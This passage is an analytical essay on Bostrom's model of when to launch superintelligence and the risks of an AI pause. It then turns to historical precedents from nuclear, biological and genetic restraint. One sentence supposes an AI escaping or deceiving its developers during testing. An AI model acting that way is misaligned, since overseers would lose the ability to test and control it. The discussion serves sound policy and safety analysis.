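| Basic model | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| With discounting and better life | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| With all three | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Bostrom regards the general pattern as robust and advises readers not to dwell on particular numbers. The results for fast progress are stable. But for slow progress, the recommended wait ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on how much people value years in the distant future and years of better life. Nobody knows how quickly alignment research lowers the risk, so a government could not use the model to choose between a short pause and a long one.

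The constant death rate also overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's population, whereas a rate of 1/40 implies more than 200 million deaths a year. Most people now alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, but the model applies the same death rate from the start. If the basic model used the actual rate for the first years, it would favour some delay even at 1 per cent progress and 50 per cent risk.

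The best launch date differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time left, so an early launch suits them better than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom argues that a policy giving priority to the worst off should therefore aim for an earlier date. One objection he considers is that people have had a full life by about seventy and gain little from more years. He thinks this intuition comes from the illness and loneliness of old age today, which a successful launch would remove.

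### Going fast and then pausing

Nobody can launch AGI yet, so Bostrom divides the time until launch into two parts. Phase 1 runs from now until AGI is technically ready to deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before large-scale deployment. He thinks Phase 1 will be harder to lengthen or shorten by much than Phase 2, because it depends on the difficulty of the technical problems and on investment driven by intense competition. The length of Phase 2 may be up to a few company leaders or policymakers, who by then may be giving the decision more thought.

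He also expects safety to improve faster in Phase 2 than in Phase 1. In Phase 1, researchers can study only forerunners of the system they will launch. Once the system exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He assumes risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 or 10 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that. On these assumptions, the first 1.3 years of Phase 2 cut the risk by almost half. At 5 per cent a year, the same cut would take more than twelve years.

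Suppose AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5 per cent a year until then. The best pause in Phase 2 is about nine months if the risk today is 20 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent, and five years if it is 95 per cent. The figure of 1.3 years recurs throughout Bostrom's results because he assumes the fast progress will last exactly that long.

If a decision-maker could also shorten Phase 1, doing so would often be the best choice under the model. If AGI is 20 years away, progress is 5 per cent a year and the risk is 50 per cent, the best plan is to obtain AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 18.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

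In another version of the model, nobody knows how likely the system is to kill everyone, and researchers test it as they improve it. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20 per cent risk passes four times out of five. Even these weak tests help. In one scenario, the average launch comes 3.2 years into Phase 2 with tests, compared with 1.3 years without them, and the risk at launch falls from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. In another, testing brings the launch forward by about two years at slightly higher risk. A pause that ends when the evidence is good enough is therefore better than one with a fixed length, provided that those in charge will delay the launch after a bad result.

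### How a pause could backfire

These calculations treat the launch date as something a single decision-maker can set, which nobody can. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. They concern the campaign, the design of the pause, evasion, side effects and the difficulty of ending it:

- A campaign can do damage without achieving a pause. If no catastrophe follows, people may stop believing those who warned of one. The campaign may also draw governments' attention to AI's strategic value and intensify their competition, radicalise some supporters, or provoke AI companies into sidelining safety researchers.
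- A pause can come too early, so that people think it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful. Or it can consist of badly designed rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger.
- Work can continue in less scrupulous hands, in military programmes exempt from the pause, or in secret in countries that signed an agreement. Accusations of cheating could cause conflict.
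- A pause that works can still bring on a recession and make people more hostile to each other. It can prolong the dangers of existing AI and other technologies, require oppressive enforcement, or leave an overhang of chips and algorithms.
- A short moratorium can harden into a permanent ban.

Bostrom concedes that even a failed campaign might do some good, for example by making governments more willing to pay for safety research. A reader who favours a pause replied in the forum discussion that much of the list describes pauses that fail, and that a successful one would also stop work on chips and algorithms. If such a pause is achievable, this answers the point about overhang, but a government deciding whether to attempt a pause that may only partly succeed still has to count the chance of evasion as a drawback.

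### Three kinds of pause

A company that reaches AGI ahead of its rivals could use its lead to take extra precautions and still launch first. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive. It needs no regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger is clear enough, the competitor might agree to stop too, perhaps under some government pressure, and the pause would last longer. But he writes that nobody can currently tell who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. Many of his scenarios call for a pause of 1.3 years, which a company acting alone could probably not complete.

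A government moratorium could last longer, but Bostrom thinks it would raise the risk of bureaucracy, military control and leaders using AI to seize power. He expects a moratorium that officials adopt on practical grounds to be easier to lift than one that follows a mass movement against superintelligence itself. A government could instead permit AGI once it met certain safety standards. He thinks this might be better in theory, though the standards would be hard to write precisely.

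An international prohibition that covered every frontier system and had effective verification might avoid some of the military dangers. But development could not continue in any country, so Bostrom thinks this is the most likely of these pauses to become permanent, and its enforcers might eventually create a global tyranny. If enforcement were weak, development would continue in the least cooperative states or in secret. He is more hopeful about limited agreements. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close to being built, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty with no time limit, which Bostrom criticises.

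Bostrom explains how people might postpone a launch forever without deciding to. A swimmer can keep putting off getting into cold water for another minute, and the people in charge of AGI could do the same each time the launch date arrived. This could happen even if nobody was inconsistent, because each generation of people with influence may prefer to wait a few more decades if those people are always neither very old nor very sick. He thinks competition would probably prevent this while several developers were active, but he worries about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

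Bostrom gives no probability for a permanent ban, but his fear of one means he thinks a lasting halt is possible. In 2014, by contrast, he put the chance that everyone would hold back at "almost nil". A permanent ban on only AI would also refute his technological completion conjecture.

### Objections and Bostrom's replies

The paper leaves out future generations, to whom Bostrom had earlier given the most weight. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he took the impersonal view and showed that even a very long delay in technological development could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk. A small change to the 2026 model shows how much this omission matters. Suppose that success is equally valuable whenever it comes, and that the only drawback of waiting is that some other disaster might destroy humanity first, with a chance of, say, 0.1 per cent a year (an invented figure). If the risk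 from launching starts at 50 per cent and safety progress cuts it by 10 per cent a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 38. If progress cuts it by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait rises from zero to about 170 years.

Even a modest concern for later generations makes the best wait before launch much longer. One reader recalculated the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a risk of 20 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, the wait increased from eight months to 11 years, and these people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. Across Bostrom's range of risks and rates, every launch came at least four years later. The reader also found an error in a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. For a risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the wait should be 31.4 years,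 not 14.3.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". If anyone calls the paper reckless, he argues, Bostrom can answer that he was only following one perspective to its conclusions. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for publishing this analysis first and postponing the one that counts future people.

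Bostrom had replied in a similar way on the forum, saying he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more complicated and more plausible view, and that philosophers can reasonably examine such parts one at a time. He added that governments behave more as if they were serving their existing citizens than as if they were serving all possible future people equally. Oliver Habryka, another participant, answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. The reader's recalculation supports Habryka, since giving up a tenth of one's life expectancy is still far from treating all generations equally.

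People may also want things the model does not include. Jan Kulveit, who criticised technological determinism in his own posts, pointed out in the discussion that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. He thought the surgery comparison left out the patient's wishes and let a planner decide. Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss concern for children, which favours waiting, and concern for ageing parents, which favours haste. He added that one can analyse a choice without settling who should make it. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for speeding up AI, and Bostrom admitted this was plausible.

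Häggström wants informed consent, and suggests that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. He guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of dying in 2030 in return for a thousand-year life. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom's evidence about preferences is also weak, because the health economists he relies on studied how people value ordinary lengths of life, and he applies their results to lives lasting centuries.

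Bostrom considers the possibility that medicine could extend life without superintelligence, which would remove much of the reason for haste. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. One reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he works out many scenarios for progress in AI safety. Bostrom gave no figure in his reply, but said that longevity medicine had progressed slowly and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counted as another reason to pause as late as possible. The missing estimate matters most for young people, who have the best chance of living to see a breakthrough.

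Other readers doubted that everyone would share the benefits. The average of 1,400 years assumes that the treatments reach the whole population, but companies or governments might keep them for a few. Another reader discussed a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone counts the same as certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live much longer. The reader thought the certain killing monstrous but still better than the risk of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are reasons to reject the killing, but he didn't explain why anyone should prefer to risk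 extinction.

The advice to go fast and then pause also depends on the burst of safety progress in Phase 2, and Bostrom assumes the size of that burst without evidence from any comparable technology. Researchers plausibly learn more from a finished system than from earlier versions. But in his model the AI can kill everyone only at launch, so developers can study it for years without that danger. If the AI could escape or deceive them during testing, Phase 2 would carry some of the risk it is meant to remove. Reaching Phase 2 sooner would then be less attractive, and time spent on safety during Phase 1 would be more valuable.

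## Nuclear weapons: known designs, scarce material

Bostrom's argument assumes that knowledge spreads and cannot be taken back. Nuclear weapons are a good test of how much follows from that, because the basic knowledge became public almost immediately. Donald MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the US government published a fairly detailed history of its bomb project in 1945. In 1979 it went to court to stop a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. It lost, and the attempt drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed parts of it. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today. In Bostrom's thought experiment, where a bomb can be made from common materials, anyone with the same knowledge could have built one.

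### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested a bomb in 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning the unknown number of states that might follow. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how far a newcomer could get with public information alone. It gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two recent physics PhDs. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of the three had much experience in nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

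The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, reconstructed the rules from declassified documents. The physicists could use anything in the open literature and get unclassified help with computing, but they had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the members' facial expressions might have revealed whether an idea was right. Their goal was a weapon that, in small numbers, would give a small country significant influence in its foreign relations.

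The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took about three. The physicists chose the harder of the two known types of atomic bomb, partly because it was more efficient and partly because they found it more interesting. Two critics of the experiment said a real government might care more about quick results. The team finished its design in December 1966 and presented it for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The designers considered it credible without a test explosion, though they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. James Frank, a veteran designer at the laboratory, told them their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima. It would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck but not on a missile.

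The result shows that a few able people could design a bomb from published sources, but nobody built the device. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done the same, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew when they started that a bomb was possible, unlike the scientists of the wartime project. The laboratory's cost estimates are a better guide to what a real country would have faced. The design took about three person-years. Making the plutonium would have required a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, several hundred staff, and about $10 million a year to run, and this was the main expense of the imaginary programme.

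### Knowledge that nobody can write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, dispute the common belief that the bomb cannot be uninvented. They accept that textbook physics will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but argue that making weapons also takes tacit knowledge. These are skills, like riding a bicycle, that people cannot fully put into words and must learn by practice or from someone who has them. If design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, these skills might die out with the people who had them. States could still build nuclear weapons, but they would have to reinvent much of the work.

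MacKenzie and Spinardi's first evidence comes from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Its planners thought the hard part would be producing the fissile material. Their first plans, from late 1942, provided for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, mostly because the physicists had underestimated the engineering problems. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. The designers among them insisted that even the best computer models left out important physics, and that they needed judgement formed through years of design and testing.

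Later programmes had similar trouble. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb. Even with Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists took four years to build their version, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory, but the British bomb still took five years and ended up with a different design. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and needed several years to master it. MacKenzie quotes an American official as saying that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

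These delays are hard to interpret, as MacKenzie and Spinardi admit. Each country had to produce the material as well as the weapon, so nobody knows how long the weapon alone would have taken. Some of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to stress that computer models were not enough. A country can also buy equipment that earlier programmes had to build, and it can acquire some of the skills from civilian nuclear power. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, MacKenzie and Spinardi added that people willing to take short cuts might assemble a crude device fairly quickly.

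The Livermore experiment and the argument about tacit knowledge conflict less than they appear to. Frank told officials that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. The three physicists had produced blueprints, and a country that obtained them would still have needed skilled engineers. It could have trained them, as every country that persisted did. Lost skills therefore give a halt some extra time, which some advocates of disarmament want to use deliberately. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the ways to make disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling the materials and institutions of a weapons programme.

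### Why governments control the material

An atomic bomb needs material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. In practice this means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is the wrong isotope, and separating the right one takes a specialised industrial plant. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and extract it from the radioactive fuel. Both routes require buildings, equipment and a supply of uranium. Inspectors can visit a plant and weigh what it produces, but they have no way to inspect physicists' knowledge.

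The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this work through its safeguards, the system of inspections by which it checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. A state declares its material and keeps accounts of it, much as a bank does with money. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they measure:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

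Suppose a plant begins the year with 400 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 1,000 and ships 900. It should have 500 left, so if inspectors find 494, 6 kilograms are missing. But if the measurements could be wrong by 10 kilograms in total, the difference may be only measurement error. The larger the plant, the more material a dishonest operator could hide within the margin of error, so inspectors also use cameras and seals to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

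Inspectors also need to discover a theft before the thief can build a bomb. As the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran, the agency aims to detect the diversion of one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount from which someone might make a weapon, within a month. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That November, the IAEA's Director General reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but that Iran had not yet restored full inspections. The IAEA needs a state's permission to enter, so it can raise the alarm when a state refuses but can't force its way in.

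Even if inspectors account for all declared material, a state could also have a secret plant. The IAEA can give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material only if the state has accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. For 2024, a table by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency shows that the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 190 states under safeguards. For another 92, it could conclude this only about declared material, and for 15 small programmes under outdated agreements it drew no conclusion. Most of the remaining states have nuclear weapons and let inspectors into only some of their facilities. Even the most developed inspection system for a dangerous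 technology thus gives full assurance about fewer than half the states it covers, though many of the others have little or no nuclear industry.

### The Baruch Plan

The first proposal for international control, a March 1946 report for the US State Department that Robert Oppenheimer helped to write, concluded that inspections and policing could not prevent the spread of the bomb if countries kept their own nuclear industries. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its weapons. The plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the report.

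President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of this plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no great power could veto them. In his speech of 14 June 1946, he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). The Soviet government objected to admitting inspectors immediately in return for an American promise to disarm later. Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026). The IAEA, founded in 1957, received far weaker powers than the plan had proposed.

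The plan failed even though only one country had the bomb and fewer parties had to agree than at any later time. Bostrom expects commitments about superintelligence to be easier to obtain early, while nobody knows who will be ahead. In 1946 everyone knew the United States was ahead, and the Soviet Union would have had to give up its chance of catching up before the United States gave up anything. An agreement between equally advanced rivals would not have this particular problem.

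But governments did take the plan seriously. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. A proposal that seems politically impossible today may therefore become official policy after a shock. In 1946 the shock was not enough, because each side distrusted the other more than it feared the weapon.

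### How far the bomb spread

On 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the bomb (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026) lists nine nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Only six countries have acquired nuclear weapons since Kennedy spoke, and one of them, South Africa, has since given them up.

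Kennedy made this forecast to defend negotiations for a ban on nuclear tests, and he said these numbers might come about "unless we are successful". Controls also don't account for the whole difference. Some countries that could have built a bomb relied on an ally's weapons instead, and others saw little use for one. Still, the number of states with the technical ability to make nuclear weapons has grown much faster than the number that have them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that countries acquire every powerful weapon they know how to build.

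The main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards. In exchange, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to work towards disarmament.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so building nuclear weapons did not violate it. Iraq joined but pursued a secret weapons programme. It had not solved the problems of making either the material or the weapon before its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it may now have about 60 warheads. Signing the treaty therefore did not reliably stop a determined government, although having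 to produce material in secret slowed the attempt and gave other countries time to react.

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given all of them up. It dismantled a small arsenal, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and admitted in 1993 that the weapons had existed. It gave them up as apartheid and the Cold War were ending, when its government had less use for a deterrent. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, American intelligence followed the programme in reasonable detail even though it was small and secret. South Africa's decision shows that a state can surrender such a capability, but it is weak evidence that a great power would, since South Africa had few weapons and no nuclear rival.

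The older arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War, but no other state has eliminated its own. SIPRI counted 12,187 warheads in January 2026. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that about 9,745 of these were available for use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces expired in February 2026, and in May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Controlling material has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and limited the number of countries that own them, but it has done little to disarm those that already had them.

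### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

Advocates of international limits on AI often cite this history. ControlAI, which campaigns for such limits, argues in *Cold War to Code War* that the Baruch Plan and the later American-Soviet missile agreements should inform the design of AI treaties, because the missile agreements showed that bitter rivals can cooperate when survival is at stake. Signore Galilei draws the more cautious lesson that targeted enforcement of part of a technology may be far more feasible than a world monopoly over it.

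AI and nuclear weapons are most alike in their dependence on a physical input that few can produce. Few countries can enrich uranium, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. The experience of Los Alamos also suggests that a rival with a frontier company's published methods would need time to learn to use them.

The comparison is weaker in other respects:

- Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium have few civilian uses, so most countries lose little by going without them. Advanced chips run commercial services in almost every industry. A limit on them would cost far more, and an owner would always have a legitimate reason for having them.
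- Pakistan needed years to turn a design into a bomb. Someone who steals the weights of an AI model has the finished product and can run it on suitable chips the same day. The tacit knowledge that went into training the model is no obstacle to the thief.
- No improvement in design lets a bomb work without fissile material, but because of algorithmic progress a limit on chips would have to become stricter every year.
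- Hiroshima showed the world what an atomic bomb does before diplomats began to negotiate. The dangers of future technologies may not be visible in this way before governments have to act, as BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a collection for students of AI policy, points out.

Those who reject the analogy can also argue that nuclear controls were meant only to keep the number of owners small. A world with nine nuclear powers counts as a partial success because none of them has used a bomb in war since 1945. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could overpower everyone, governments would have to stop even the first builder, and nobody stopped the United States from building the first nuclear bomb. The nuclear case does show that controls on a scarce input can hold back most countries for decades after the science is public,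 which is longer than any of the pauses in Bostrom's main scenarios.

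## Moratoria and bans in biology

Nuclear controls depend on material that few countries can make. Biology has no equivalent bottleneck, because thousands of laboratories have the basic equipment and microbes reproduce. Attempts to halt biological research have therefore relied on scientists' agreement, research funding, medical law and, for weapons, an international treaty. How well these attempts have worked bears on Bostrom's premise that no authority can stop everyone who might try to build superintelligence.

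### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. In the early 1970s the American biochemist Paul Berg made some that included genes from a tumour virus. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that these genes might get into bacteria in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he suspended that line of work.

Other laboratories went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 they had shown that engineered genes worked inside bacteria. Several scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to respond, and the Academy turned to Berg. In April 1974 he met seven colleagues in Massachusetts, and they wrote an open letter asking researchers everywhere to observe a moratorium until an international conference could assess the hazards. *Science* published the letter that July. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the request covered only the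 experiments they thought most dangerous, chiefly those involving animal tumour viruses and those that might make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

Many scientists objected to the recombinant DNA moratorium, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that everyone complied. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* also reports full compliance and calls the moratorium the first in the history of science. No breach came to light, but nobody inspected laboratories, so one could have gone unnoticed.

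The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. Despite some loud dissent, the participants decided to resume the research under strict rules. The moratorium had lasted about seven months. In July 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. Congress never turned them into law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them.

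The guidelines could be amended, and the NIH began relaxing them in the late 1970s as experience suggested that the dangers were small. Berg reports that scientists later carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. The moratorium did little to slow commercial development. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force, and one of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

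### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change, including any mistakes. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports a scientific consensus that the technique is too dangerous to use to produce children, and says that 70 countries have laws against doing so. Many countries do, however, permit laboratory research on embryos under strict rules.

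The American ban on clinical studies of edited embryos consists of about 100 words that Congress has added to spending bills every year for roughly a decade, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). The wording prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering any such study. Legally, the ban is a pause that lapses unless Congress renews it each year.

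In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. He has served the sentence. The norm had failed to stop him, but others did not rush to follow. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who spent six years in the field, told Undark he had seen no sign that anyone wanted to take embryo editing towards the clinic until several companies appeared in 2025.

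Two of those companies have closed, though no government forced them to. Manhattan Genomics failed after its founders fell out, and Bootstrap Bio stopped operating in late 2025, according to a *Wired* article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Cathy Tie, a founder of Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics, which tests editing tools on cells from donated embryos at a laboratory in New York. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy* (2026) reports that she hopes the results will persuade Congress to lift the ban. Preventive, in San Francisco, does similar research.

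Founders could also go abroad. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biotechnology entrepreneur Max Berry suggested implanting edited embryos in another country and said someone with enough money could probably do it within 12 to 24 months. Preventive has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Origin says it will work only in the United States.

Supporters of the norm have been trying to strengthen it. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium in May 2025 and repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), citing news of the commercial efforts. Japan already prohibited heritable editing but had no penalties for it. In July 2026 it passed a law that introduces criminal penalties from July 2027, according to a Ukrainian news report,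 UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному*. Patent owners can also help, as the Broad Institute does by forbidding licensees of the newer, more precise editing tools to use them for heritable changes.

The norm has lasted much longer than the recombinant DNA moratorium, but it rests partly on safety concerns that scientists could resolve. Two studies in 2026 found that a newer method causes fewer large errors in embryos, although some embryos still ended up with a mixture of edited and unedited cells. If scientists solve the remaining safety problems, opponents will have to rely on arguments about inequality and designer babies, which people agree on much less.

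### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, though they may work with dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines.

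The convention gave nobody the job of checking compliance. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because a plant that grows microbes for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons. Inspectors also can't account for microbes as they do for uranium, because a small stock can become a large one within days.

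The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant, but the convention gave them no right to inspect it.

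Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, began to expose the deception in 1989, when he defected to Britain and described what he knew. In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it, but Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors. The breach had continued for about 17 years after the convention took effect, and it came to light only because of a defector and the collapse of the Soviet state.

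A government that wants a forbidden weapon has to weigh the weapon's value against the chance of exposure. If, to use invented numbers, a secret programme would bring the government 10 units of benefit and exposure would do it 50 units of harm, cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent. A treaty without inspections can leave the chance well below that. Inspections can also reassure a suspicious member that others are complying. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated in 1992, said he had believed that the United States was running a secret programme until he visited its former weapons sites.

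### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Known organisms use almost entirely one form of each. Mirror life, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating it. They argued that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

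The warning was unusual because it came at least ten years before anyone was likely to be able to create mirror bacteria. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria might be possible within 10 to 30 years and that some of the group had spent years working towards them. Common Dreams reported that the biologist Kate Adamala had been trying to create a mirror cell and changed direction the year before. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the EU, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. As of July 2026, no group was known to be trying to create mirror life.

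Official bodies began to respond to the risks of mirror life in 2026. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary by the hosts of a September conference on the subject, lists the main steps. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in March of extraordinarily high risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a global moratorium. In July the United States classed the creation of mirror organisms among the experiments too dangerous for federal funding. However, no binding international ban exists, and limits on public funding do not cover privately funded work. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American policymakers to start on legislation and treaties now because both take so long.

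Supporters of a halt disagree about where it should begin. Individual mirror molecules are useful in medicine, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, and hardly anyone wants to stop research on them. But some of that research also makes a mirror organism easier to build. Banning only the final step would let the preparatory work continue, while a much earlier ban would deprive patients of new drugs. The Singapore hosts suggest that scrutiny should increase as research gets closer to an organism that can reproduce.

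It is also unclear how a moratorium on mirror life could end. Scientists were able to test recombinant DNA in secure laboratories and relax the rules as the results came in. But no one can confirm the worst claims about mirror bacteria, such as that they would spread unchecked through the environment, without creating the bacteria. A moratorium that lasts until safety is proven could therefore become a permanent ban. That may be acceptable to the signatories, since they see almost no benefit in the organism itself.

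### Why some restraint lasted longer

The recombinant DNA moratorium required very little of the researchers who observed it. They belonged to a small profession, many of them knew each other, and most American researchers depended on the same funder. They also knew that a conference would soon decide whether they could resume the research. Berg thought it mattered that the warning came from the researchers themselves, before organised opposition had formed. By 2004 he doubted that the same method would work for other disputes in biology, because economic self-interest and irreconcilable moral views had become much stronger.

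The norm against heritable editing has had to restrain people who never agreed to it, including investors and foreign clinics. It has lasted partly because its central prohibition is simple, a breach requires a pregnancy and a child, and governments can punish doctors. A researcher who wants recognition also has to reveal what he did, as He Jiankui found, whereas a weapons programme needs no publicity. Unlike the molecular biologists of 1974, the Soviet government had signed a formal promise, but it could hide a violation more easily than they could and had more to gain from one.

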